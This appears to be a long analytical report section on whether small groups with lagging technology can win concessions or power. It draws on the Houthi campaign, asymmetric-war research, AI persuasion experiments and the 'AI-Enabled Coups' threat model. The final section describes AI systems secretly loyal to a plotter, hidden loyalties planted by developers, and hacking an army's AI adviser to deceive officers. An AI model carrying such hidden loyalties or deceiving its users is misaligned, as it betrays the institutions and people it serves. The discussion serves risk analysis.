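The Houthis paused their attacks when Israel and Hamas agreed a ceasefire in January 2025. When Israel stopped aid from entering Gaza in early March, the Houthis threatened Israeli shipping again, and on 15 March President Trump ordered a much heavier bombing campaign than his predecessor's. It lasted 52 days and cost more than $1 billion. The United States lost three $60 million fighter jets in accidents and about six $30 million surveillance drones to Houthi fire, according to the Washington Examiner's *Is Trump's war with the Houthis really over?*.

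Trump wanted results within 30 days and lost patience when they did not come, according to Israel Hayom's *NYT reveals major failure in Trump's Houthi campaign* (2025). His commanders had proposed a campaign of at least eight months, according to a Reuters report carried by gCaptain. On 6 May he announced that the Houthis had "capitulated". ACLED's *Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025) contrasts this claim with the terms that Oman, the mediator, published a few hours later, under which neither side would attack the other.

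The Houthis had offered almost the same thing in April. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, quotes a senior Houthi official who said on 11 April that the group would stop its operations against the United States if the Americans stopped bombing Yemen. The demand therefore came before the change in American conduct, and the reported reasons for that change were cost and delay. This is fairly good evidence that the Houthis had leverage. The Pentagon maintains that its bombing made the truce possible, and the bombing did kill many mid-ranking Houthi fighters. Both accounts could be partly true, since the Houthis also had reason to want the bombing to end.

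The truce left out Israel. In July 2025 the Houthis sank two cargo ships, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C, and killed at least four sailors. The Media Line's *Houthi Sea Drones Sink 2 Cargo Ships, Shatter Red Sea Truce* reports that both ships had recent business ties to Israel. The United States did not resume its bombing.

### A bargaining example

A stronger party can rationally give way to an opponent it could defeat. Suppose a war costs it c a month, it expects to need n more months, and it has a probability p of winning. Conceding would cost it V, which includes lost prestige as well as money. It gains by fighting on only if:

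n × c < p × V

Say the war costs $0.5 billion a month and conceding would cost $2 billion. At the start, the government thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning within a month. It would spend $0.5 billion for an expected benefit of $1.6 billion, so it fights. Two months later the opponent is still firing, and the generals ask for eight more months and estimate a 50 per cent chance of success. The government would now have to spend $4 billion for an expected benefit of $1 billion, so it settles.

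In those two months, the weaker side had to convince the government that the war would be long. It could do this without winning a battle, by surviving and continuing to fire. Better weapons would have helped, but worse ones were enough as long as it could keep using them.

The size of the demand matters as much as endurance. If conceding would cost the government $100 billion, for example because the opponent wants to replace it, the expected benefit of fighting is $50 billion, far more than the $4 billion cost. The same weapons can therefore win a small concession but fail to win a large one. The Houthis asked the United States only to stop a campaign it had begun seven weeks earlier.

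### Why strong states lose small wars

The political scientist Andrew Mack gave a similar explanation in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), written as the United States was losing in Vietnam. He argued that the weaker side in such a war fights for survival, while the stronger side's survival is not at risk. The stronger government can't justify full mobilisation, so its public and politicians argue about whether the war is worth fighting. The weaker side wins if it keeps fighting for longer than they are willing to, even if it never defeats their army.

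Ivan Arreguín-Toft doubted that a difference in stakes could fully explain why weak sides win, because strong states sometimes treat small wars as vital and because it does not explain why weak sides win more often now than they used to. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) he compared wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the other's power, measured as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces. The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of them. Its share of wins rose from about 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 per cent after 1950.

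His explanation was about strategy. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's forces in battle, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla war, aims to wear down the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides chose the same kind of approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time when they chose opposite kinds. Bombing launchers that the enemy keeps moving into bunkers looks like such a mismatch.

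The figures depend on a lot of judgement, because both sides often change strategy during a war but each war has to fit one category. Many of the weak sides that won after 1950 were fighting colonial powers that had other reasons to leave. The sample also includes only wars, so it leaves out rebels whom the police arrested in the first week. A group of twenty people would most likely be among the missing cases, so the 30 per cent figure is no guide to its chances.

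Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) put more weight on what the strong state wants. Such a state usually succeeds if it can take its objective, such as a piece of land, by force, and fails more often if it needs the other side to change its behaviour. That fits the Red Sea well, because the Houthis could keep ships away with a few surviving launchers and only they could decide to stop. Jeffrey Record's *Beating Goliath* (2007) stressed foreign help, without which weak sides have seldom won.

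### The war of 2026

The Houthis mostly stayed out of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In July they resumed missile and drone attacks on Saudi Arabia, which has backed the Yemeni government since 2015. On 20 July they declared an embargo on Saudi shipping in response to what they called a Saudi blockade of Yemen. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026) records that they claimed attacks on at least nine ships in the first five weeks, and that other parties confirmed four of them. One attack in August killed four sailors and two rescuers, according to ARY News' *Four crew, two rescuers killed in Red Sea attack* (2026).

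In September Houthi ground forces overran Yemen's Red Sea coast, including the island of Perim in the strait. Saudi Arabia asked Trump for help. According to The Irish Times' *Trump gets caught in a dilemma over a Saudi plea* (2026), he wavered, then decided not to join air strikes for now. ABC News' *Trump administration has no plans to strike Houthis for now* (2026) reports that he offered intelligence and help with targeting. gCaptain's *U.S. Held Secret Talks With Houthis After Red Sea Offensive, Reuters Reports* (2026) reports that Houthi representatives met American officials in Oman that same month and promised to keep the 2025 truce.

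The truce may have been more useful to the Houthis in September 2026 than when they made it, since it helped keep American bombers away from their offensive. But the United States was also deep in an unpopular war with Iran, with elections weeks away, and Wermenbol cites both as reasons for its reluctance.

Yemeni government troops later pulled back from the strait to protect Aden, the government's temporary capital. This let the Houthis retake Perim, from which they can send armed speedboats after ships and save their missiles, according to Il Nautilus' *Gli Houthi riconquistano le posizioni sullo Stretto di Bab el Mandeb* (2026) ("The Houthis regain their positions on the Bab el-Mandeb strait"). By late November the Houthis were about 60 kilometres from Aden.

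The results of the whole campaign varied with the demand:

| Whom the Houthis pressed | What they wanted | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping companies | No trade with Israel, later none with Saudi Arabia | Most container lines avoided the Red Sea for over two years |
| Israel | An end to the Gaza war and blockade | No concession clearly due to the attacks |
| United States | An end to the bombing | Bombing ended in May 2025 and had not resumed |
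| Saudi Arabia | An end to its support for the Yemeni government, open ports, compensation | No agreement |
| Yemeni government | Control of the country | Coast lost, Aden still in government hands |

The Saudi row is a useful check on the bargaining example. Houthi missiles and drones strike at Saudi landmarks every week, doing more harm than the United States suffered. The kingdom has kept fighting because agreeing would mean abandoning an ally and leaving a hostile force in charge next door. In *Yemen war can end 'tomorrow' if Houthis come to the table* (2026), its coalition's spokesman tells Reuters that the coalition will keep up the pressure for as long as necessary. Israel also had far more at stake in Gaza than in Red Sea trade. It kept fighting in Gaza for almost two years after the first attacks on ships, and its air strikes killed the Houthis' prime minister and military chief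 of staff.

The Houthis now say all ships except Saudi ones are safe, and many owners seem to believe them. Mereja Media's *Shipping lines return to Suez* reports that 1,550 ships used the canal in November 2026, a third more than a year earlier. Traffic through the Bab el-Mandeb was still only about 25 ships a day, compared with 75 before the attacks. The return of the big container lines supports Schelling's point that people comply with a threat when they expect to be spared. Their return also means the Houthis are pressing fewer governments at once.

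The Houthis may also have made money from the attacks. UN experts estimated in 2024 that they collected about $180 million a month from shipping companies for safe passage, according to Long War Journal's *Houthis portray steadfast support for Iran, reportedly consider Red Sea toll* (2026). The Houthis deny this.

### How much depended on Iran

Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, examined more than 800 components from shipments that anti-Houthi forces had seized. The National's *Houthis expanding weapons cache with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026) reports that the parts came as kits for at least ten types of missile, labelled with their Iranian names. Only 5 per cent of the components were made in Iran. The rest came from 16 other countries and territories, so Iran seems to have mainly designed the weapons, gathered the parts and shipped them.

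The Houthis need this help less for drones. UN monitors found that the group now builds attack drones from smuggled and commercially available parts, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*. Business Today's *How Chinese parts are helping Houthis build weapons inside Yemen* adds that a buyer could order much of one model from Chinese shopping websites. Even so, Marib Press' *تقرير دولي يكشف شبكة الإمداد العالمية للحوثيين* ("International report reveals the Houthis' global supply network") reports that a study based on about 150 interviews concluded that the direct supply route from Iran was still the most important.

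Without Iran, the Houthis could probably still threaten merchant ships with drones today, but they would have struggled to get that far alone. They would also have far fewer missiles that can reach Riyadh or endanger a warship. Record's point about foreign help applies to them. A small group that downloads an AI model gets something like the Iranian designs, but not the trainers, the parts or the ten years of practice.

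### Cheap drones and the fall of Assad

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that was once al-Qaida's branch in Syria, did win control of a state. It attacked the Syrian army near Aleppo on 27 November 2024 and took the city within days. On 8 December President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia, and the group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became the country's ruler.

The group had a drone unit that attacked tanks, positions and officers with small, cheap aircraft, including some that pilots steered by video. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that Ukrainian intelligence had sent it about 150 such drones and 20 experienced operators a few weeks earlier. His sources thought this help played only a modest part in Assad's fall.

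The course of the offensive suggests the same about drones in general. They probably helped the group break through the prepared lines west of Aleppo, where the army resisted. But in the south, local fighters without a comparable drone force captured Daraa and reached Damascus at about the same time as the group's own columns, or earlier. Rebels in the north-west had also been using home-made drones since at least 2018, when a swarm attacked Russian bases, but the army still retook a good deal of territory over the next two years.

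Assad's position had changed more than the rebels' technology. Russia had moved much of its attention to Ukraine, and Israel had just badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him. His soldiers earned so little that he ordered a 50 per cent pay rise during the offensive, but by then many were already taking off their uniforms. The army's collapse explains most of the outcome, and drones may explain why the collapse began when and where it did.

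The group also had much of what Cortés had lacked at first, and drones could not have replaced it. Its forces, including allies, numbered in the tens of thousands, and it had governed several million people in Idlib province for years. When it reached Damascus, it asked Assad's prime minister to keep public institutions working until a handover.

### How little AI was involved

Neither group is known to have used AI in a way that affected its results. UN experts found motors, batteries, satellite navigation units and flight controllers based on Pixhawk, an open design that hobbyists also use, in Houthi weapons, according to i24NEWS's *شبكات إمداد معقدة وتقنيات تجارية.. كيف يوسّع الحوثيون قدراتهم العسكرية؟* ("Complex supply networks and commercial technologies: how are the Houthis expanding their military capabilities?"). Such a controller can keep a drone stable and fly it along a set route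 without recognising anything around it.

The Houthis may next adopt the kind of AI guidance already used in the war in Ukraine. Jamming there often cuts the link between a pilot and a drone in the last few hundred metres, and a small computer on board can then use image recognition to keep the drone on its target. Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80. In 2025 the American company Auterion announced a contract to send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine. Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia computing module that anyone can buy in a Russian drone that picks its own targets.

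These are the forces of states or their suppliers. Armed groups could get the same parts through the markets that already supply the Houthis, but there is no good public evidence that the Houthis have used AI guidance. In November 2026 they published film of attacks on vehicles in northern Yemen. Mereja Media's *Red Sea Weekly* (2026), which could not verify the film, reports that observers identified the weapons as drones that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable, which is very hard to jam. If the observers are right, the Houthis have found a way around jamming that needs no AI.

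AI guidance would do less against interceptors than against jamming. Suppose the Houthis launch 100 drones and the defenders shoot down 92. If 15 per cent of the remaining eight hit their targets, there would be about one hit. If better guidance raised that rate to 75 per cent, there would be six. The extra hits would matter a great deal to the people under attack, but defenders could cancel most of the gain by intercepting 98 drones instead of 92.

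A lagging model would be good enough to recognise ships, which are easy to identify on open water. The software also has to run on a small, cheap board, so a group gains little from access to the best models. The Houthis have had more difficulty choosing which ships to attack, because they have to work out from shipping records who owns and manages each one. An open-weight language model could plausibly help with that too, though nobody has shown that they use one.

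## A persuasion experiment with small and large models

A group that wants political power could try to persuade the public instead of attacking the government with ransomware, stolen data or drones. The largest experiment on AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), suggests that the group might not need the best model. The study compared 19 models, from one with half a billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the best at the time.

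### How the experiment worked

Nearly 77,000 British adults took part between December 2024 and May 2025, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one political position from a balanced set of 707 on subjects such as health care, immigration and defence. They then had a text conversation with a model told to argue for the position, and rated their agreement again. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

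The researchers measured a model's effect as the difference in average final agreement between people who had talked to it and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A typical conversation shifted people's agreement by about 9 points. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had an effect about 40 per cent larger than reading a 200-word message it had written.

### What made a model persuasive

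The researchers varied several things at once, which let them compare the effect of each:

| What changed | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
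| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive, but the advantage grew slowly. If one model used k times as much computing power in training as another, the estimated difference between them is:

extra points = 1.59 × log₁₀(k)

A rival with five times as much computing power would gain about 1.1 points, and one with 100 times as much would gain 3.2. Even this pattern was unreliable among finished commercial models, where the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the much larger GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

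For a lagging group, the most important result is that extra training for persuasion raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9. This made the model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The extra training thus offset GPT-4o's advantage in size, since GPT-4o had used roughly 50 times as much computing power, which should be worth 2.7 points by the formula.

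However, the method that worked for the small model relied on a second model, a version of GPT-4o, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This second model was trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations in which the researchers had measured how far people changed their minds. Training a model only to imitate successful conversations made it barely more persuasive. Twenty people could download Llama in an afternoon, but they would have to collect similar data themselves, because the researchers have kept the conversations private.

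Telling a model to use facts and evidence requires no training, yet it increased persuasion as much as the extra training did. Giving the model personal information about its audience added little, despite years of worry about campaigns that tailor messages to each voter.

### The cost in accuracy

Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers used an AI system to check more than 466,000 claims, and professional fact-checkers checked a sample of its ratings. The system rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a system combining all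 the methods would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims seem to have been a side effect. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

The trade-off may also be weakening. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiment, and 95.7 per cent of them passed the accuracy threshold, though this is only one model. A group that cares little about the truth would have no reason to worry about falsehoods unless journalists exposed them, since people in a later experiment could hardly tell which conversations contained more of them.

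### Do newer models change the picture?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models from 2025 on about 19,000 people. Chatbots raised the share in favour of cheaper university tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

Their results on instructions conflict with the 2025 experiment's. Telling a model to use information made Anthropic's Claude models more persuasive but OpenAI's much less so. GPT-5 moved 20 per cent of people with a plain instruction to persuade and only 11 per cent with the information-based one. A small group therefore can't simply copy the best instruction from an earlier paper, and would have to test several on its own model.

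Chen and colleagues attribute the increase in persuasiveness since earlier studies to better general capabilities. That may be part of the explanation, but their ranking of the models doesn't fully fit it. They note that Grok 4 scored twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a very hard exam, yet was the least persuasive model they tested.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger support for the idea that quantity of information matters. The researchers matched leading models against professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved people by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. When they slowed the AI to a debater's typing speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

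This is encouraging for a lagging group, because even a weak model writes far faster than a person. But speed helps only if the text is relevant, and in the 2025 experiment larger models were more accurate when the researchers gave every model the same training.

Neither of these 2026 studies included a small open model. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did include one in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They found that training it on persuasive writing made its texts more persuasive to American readers, who read fixed texts and did not converse with the model. Nobody seems to have compared a small model trained for persuasion with the best models of late 2026. The gap could be larger than it was in 2025, or the best models may be reaching a limit on how much anyone will change their mind in ten minutes.

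### Opinions fade, and actions are different

In the 2025 experiment, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. A group trying to influence a vote would have to reach people shortly before it or keep talking to them, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

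Changing an opinion also differs from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked leading models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two studies, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause.

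A small group might therefore do better to mobilise its sympathisers than to convert its opponents. The choice of strategy mattered less here too, since all eight strategies compared raised signing by 16 to 24 points. Signing a petition takes a minute, however, while someone who joins an illegal strike could lose their job. No experiment has tested whether a chatbot can persuade people to take that kind of risk.

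### The difficulty of reaching people

Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments to talk. A group outside the laboratory would have to find people willing to discuss politics with a stranger or a machine for ten minutes.

Suppose a country has 10 million voters and a group wants to move average opinion on some question by one point. If each conversation moves a person by 12.9 points, the group needs about 780,000 conversations. With a weaker model that moves people by 9 points, it needs about 1.1 million. If the change must last until a vote several months later, and only 1.9 points of the stronger model's effect survive, the group needs 5.3 million conversations, reaching more than half the electorate. Fading therefore increases the number of conversations needed far more than using the weaker model does.

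These figures are optimistic because they hold only if ordinary voters respond as paid participants do. Opinions of candidates may also be harder to change than opinions on policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in a study of the 2024 American election, a six-minute conversation with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

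*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people see it. Campaigns already pay heavily to be seen. *Video Ad Spending to Set Record for a Midterm Cycle in 2026*, in Campaigns & Elections, reported a forecast of $11.2 billion in video advertising for the American midterm elections, or $516 for each of about 22 million persuadable voters. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which surveyed 3,600 people in the United States and Britain, adds that some people may refuse to talk to a campaign's chatbot at all.

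### When opponents use the same tools

A government or a rival party can also use persuasive AI. If both sides reach the same voters and their effects subtract, a group whose model moves them 9 points would lose 3 points on net to an opponent whose model moves them 12, but would gain 9 points if unopposed. Model quality therefore matters more in a contested campaign, and a government can usually reach more people.

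In an experiment reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 per cent of participants who talked to chatbots that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31 per cent of those who talked to a balanced set. Only 83 people took part, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies behind the best models could decide which positions those models will argue for. Open-weight models have one political advantage, because the companies couldn't make that decision for a group running its own copy.

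### Influence operations

In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a covert Russian network of fake news websites, was very likely running its own copies of Meta's Llama 3 models with the safeguards removed.

The CopyCop network published articles, which were less persuasive than conversation in the 2025 experiment. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied another website with Russian ties before and after it adopted AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them about as persuasive as the old ones. AI therefore multiplied the output of a few people, but the study did not measure votes. According to Recorded Future, Russian military intelligence supported CopyCop, so the network is poor evidence of what twenty people could do alone.

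### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The American midterms of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 such adverts, which cost $137 million in total and about $620,000 each on average. The project found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign. Sponsors of the 2026 adverts included the Senate Leadership Fund and the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which are among the richest organisations in American politics.

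AI makes adverts cheaper to produce. One campaign ad maker said a scene that used to cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, thinks this could help candidates with small budgets get attention, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026). But richer campaigns can still buy more airtime to reach an audience.

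The final total was at least $187 million, and more than 90 per cent of it supported Republicans, many of whom lost. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes strategists who doubt that the adverts made much difference, partly because many were absurd. These are opinions, and a candidate can lose despite a good advert. The adverts were also one-way videos, so the result is little evidence of what chatbots could do.

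There is no good evidence that a small group has changed an election or a government's policy through AI persuasion. The closest case is Jason Palmer, a little-known businessman who beat President Joe Biden in American Samoa's Democratic contest in March 2024. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that he campaigned extensively with AI avatars, but doesn't claim that they won him the contest. He won by 51 votes to 40, so a few conversations of any kind could have decided the result.

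## AI-enabled coups: whether the plotters need the best model

Most of the groups discussed so far were outside the government they wanted to influence or replace. A president or a general already has offices, soldiers and legal authority, and may need much less from an AI system. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI companies.

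"AI-Enabled Coups" concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which it describes as far beyond the AI of 2025. Because this technology did not yet exist, the paper could not test how good an AI system would have to be to enable a coup.

### Why a coup needs other people

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview by Filan, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups. In a military coup, officers send troops to seize important buildings and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their own power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists, as happened in Venezuela. Both kinds need many people to cooperate. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that eventually handed power to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy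 with its rule.

Plotters need fewer active supporters than this might suggest. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh rejected the idea that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger force wins, or like an election, in which officers back the side they prefer. Officers in Ghana mostly told him that they wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their politics had little to do with their choice.

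Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Plotters try to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded, traditionally by seizing the main radio station. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded people that the plotters were elderly generals whose troops were deserting them. The plotters were unsure that anyone would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament.

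An invented example shows how a minority can win. Let p be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed. Staying in barracks is worth 0 to the officer. Joining is worth 1 if the coup succeeds and −9 if it fails, since losers may go to prison or worse. Resisting is worth 1 if the coup fails and −4 if it succeeds. The expected values are:

joining: p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, which is positive only if p is above 0.9

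resisting: (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p, which is positive only if p is below 0.2

An officer who thinks the coup has between a 20 and a 90 per cent chance of success does nothing. The officers' shared beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If they all think the coup has a 10 per cent chance, they resist and it fails. If they all think it has a 30 per cent chance, they stay in barracks, and plotters who hold the capital with a tenth of the army win.

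Orbach, a historian, finds the theory useful but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied closely were in Ghana. In Tokyo in 1936, some officers were considering joining a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to put it down, and nobody could defy a ruler they considered divine. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. According to WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh called this a textbook failure because plotters must also shut down the stations they are not using. Orbach doubts anyone could do that in a modern country.

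The success rate of about half is also a poor guide to a new group's chances. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move only when their prospects justify the risk, so the rate reflects their caution more than the weakness of the governments they attack. In his model, people contribute to a coup only through their weapons, their place in the chain of command and their closeness to the centre of power. Twenty hackers outside the army would therefore add nothing unless their software gave them weapons or command.

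### Exclusive access

The report describes three ways AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation. One is exclusive access, which by definition requires a lead, because a few people control much stronger AI than everyone else. The authors expect rising costs to leave fewer leading developers, and they think executives or officials inside those developers may keep the best models for themselves. Such a group could design new weapons, hack military robots or outmanoeuvre its political opponents. If everyone had the same abilities, the authors say, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could keep it in check.

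A group with a lagging AI system might still have a lead over its domestic opponents. The report points out that sharing a model helps less if one side has most of the computing power needed to run it. Suppose a president runs an open-weight model on 10,000 processors, and an opposition party downloads the same model but can afford only ten. If neither side can use a frontier model, the president has a domestic lead that matters. It is less clear that a large volume of competent work wins political struggles, and the authors say they don't know how far AI will surpass people at strategy or persuasion.

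Building a private army would take the largest lead in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that even a group outside the state might build an automated military from scratch. In Forethought's scenario, one project's AI does more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and factories then produce the weapons without human workers. A lagging model could at best help a group copy weapons that armies already have. The Houthis' experience with Iranian designs suggests that even copying would take more than software.

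Plotters might need less of a lead in AI if they rely on hacking. In one of the report's scenarios, most of an army's officers use the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few plotters hack it so that it tells everyone that the coup has the army's support and has already succeeded. In Singh's terms, this would serve the same purpose as capturing a radio station. The plotters in the scenario have the most advanced hacking tools, but GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that a weaker tool might be enough against an army that is slow to install security fixes.

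The harder condition to meet is that officers must trust the adviser and have no quick way, such as calling a colleague, to check what it tells them. Forethought also wrote in 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hackers to stage a coup by taking them over.

### AI that obeys one leader

The second route is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one person. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and the authors consider this one of history's main checks on power. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. In a crisis, the army might deploy them without deciding how they should respond to illegal orders.

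An AI-enabled coup requires AI good enough to replace the people whose refusal would matter. A mediocre model can still follow the plotters' orders when better models exist elsewhere. Surveillance is probably the easiest work to replace. If each secret police officer can follow 50 people, watching ten million adults would take 200,000 officers. If a model reads the messages first and flags 1 per cent of people, 2,000 officers can follow up. With a better model that flags only 0.1 per cent, 200 officers would be enough. Even the weaker model cuts the staff needed by 99 per cent, and its errors mostly harm the extra people it wrongly flags.

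There is some evidence that rulers don't need advanced AI systems to control people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government. It finds that their recurring features, including overreliance on automation, the merging of large databases and weak oversight, are "not necessarily tied to highly accurate or advanced AI systems". Because the study is about governments that already hold power, it is much weaker evidence that a lagging system could help someone take power.

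Soldiers are harder to replace with AI than people who read messages. Forethought wrote that robots would need significant technical progress to match humans at all physical tasks. The best systems of 2025 therefore couldn't do this, and lagging ones would reach that level later. Plotters wouldn't have to replace the whole army, though. Davidson told Filan that if 10 per cent of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent would be enough. The same would apply to openly loyal robots alongside human troops, as long as the troops expected the robots to win.

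The leader would also still depend on the people the AI could not replace. If software ran the tax office but the power stations needed 500 human engineers, those engineers could bring the country to a halt. A weaker system could replace fewer people, so the quality of the AI matters here, even though its rank among other systems doesn't.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes that AI would strengthen such regimes. It argues that strong states depend on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which machines can only simulate, so machine loyalty will be "no loyalty at all". That seems a weak objection to the coup theory, since a ruler who wants a crowd cleared needs machines that obey, even if their loyalty is simulated. The paper argues more convincingly that a state is constantly vulnerable to hacking, and that autonomous AI agents could undermine the regime or break its laws. A ruler who replaced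 the army with a lagging system would have reason to fear anyone with a better one. The lag might not prevent the coup, but it could shorten the ruler's time in power.

The supplier of a commercial model might also object to a coup and switch the model off. Anthropic switched off its best models in June 2026, though for a different reason. No supplier can switch off an open-weight model, so a cautious plotter might prefer one to a better commercial model that could stop working on the day of the coup.

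### Hidden loyalties

The third route is AI that appears to serve an institution while secretly favouring someone else. The authors think an AI company's executive would be best placed to arrange this. They say it would have been very difficult to do unnoticed in 2025, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception was basic and easy to discover. They expect the risk to grow if AI systems take over AI research and few people oversee them.

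A developer's chance of hiding a loyalty in its model depends on how its AI compares with the inspectors'. Inspectors who have better AI than the developer, or full access to the model and its training data, have a good chance of finding the loyalty. A lagging developer would therefore have little hope of deceiving a state that could inspect its products with frontier models, but might deceive one that had no competent inspectors. The paper leaves open whether detection will keep up with concealment.

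The developer would also have to win the contract. An army that can choose will usually prefer the better product, so a lagging supplier would probably need some other advantage, such as a government policy of buying only from domestic companies.

### Fewer people to cause disruption

A month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an online essay, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, argued that such models reduce the "minimum viable coalition" needed to disrupt a government. Once these models spread, a smaller and less skilled group could attack important systems. The essay predicted that competitors' models, and eventually open ones, would gain comparable abilities, which GLM-5.3 largely confirmed that August.

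In the essay's coup scenario, a small group with early access to a hacking model finds weaknesses in politically important infrastructure. It attacks during a crisis, such as a disputed election or succession, which weakens public trust and institutions' ability to coordinate. The group then uses its existing political, bureaucratic or security relationships to claim authority while the defenders struggle to respond. The essay claims only that Mythos makes the early steps (gaining access, finding weaknesses and timing the attack) more plausible.

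Twenty outsiders lack the relationships involved in the later step. Suppose an attack takes down the telephone and television networks on the day a court rules on a disputed election. If no rival to the government has troops, officers have no coup to join and may rally to the government they know. Costa Rica's government kept governing after the attack on its ministries.

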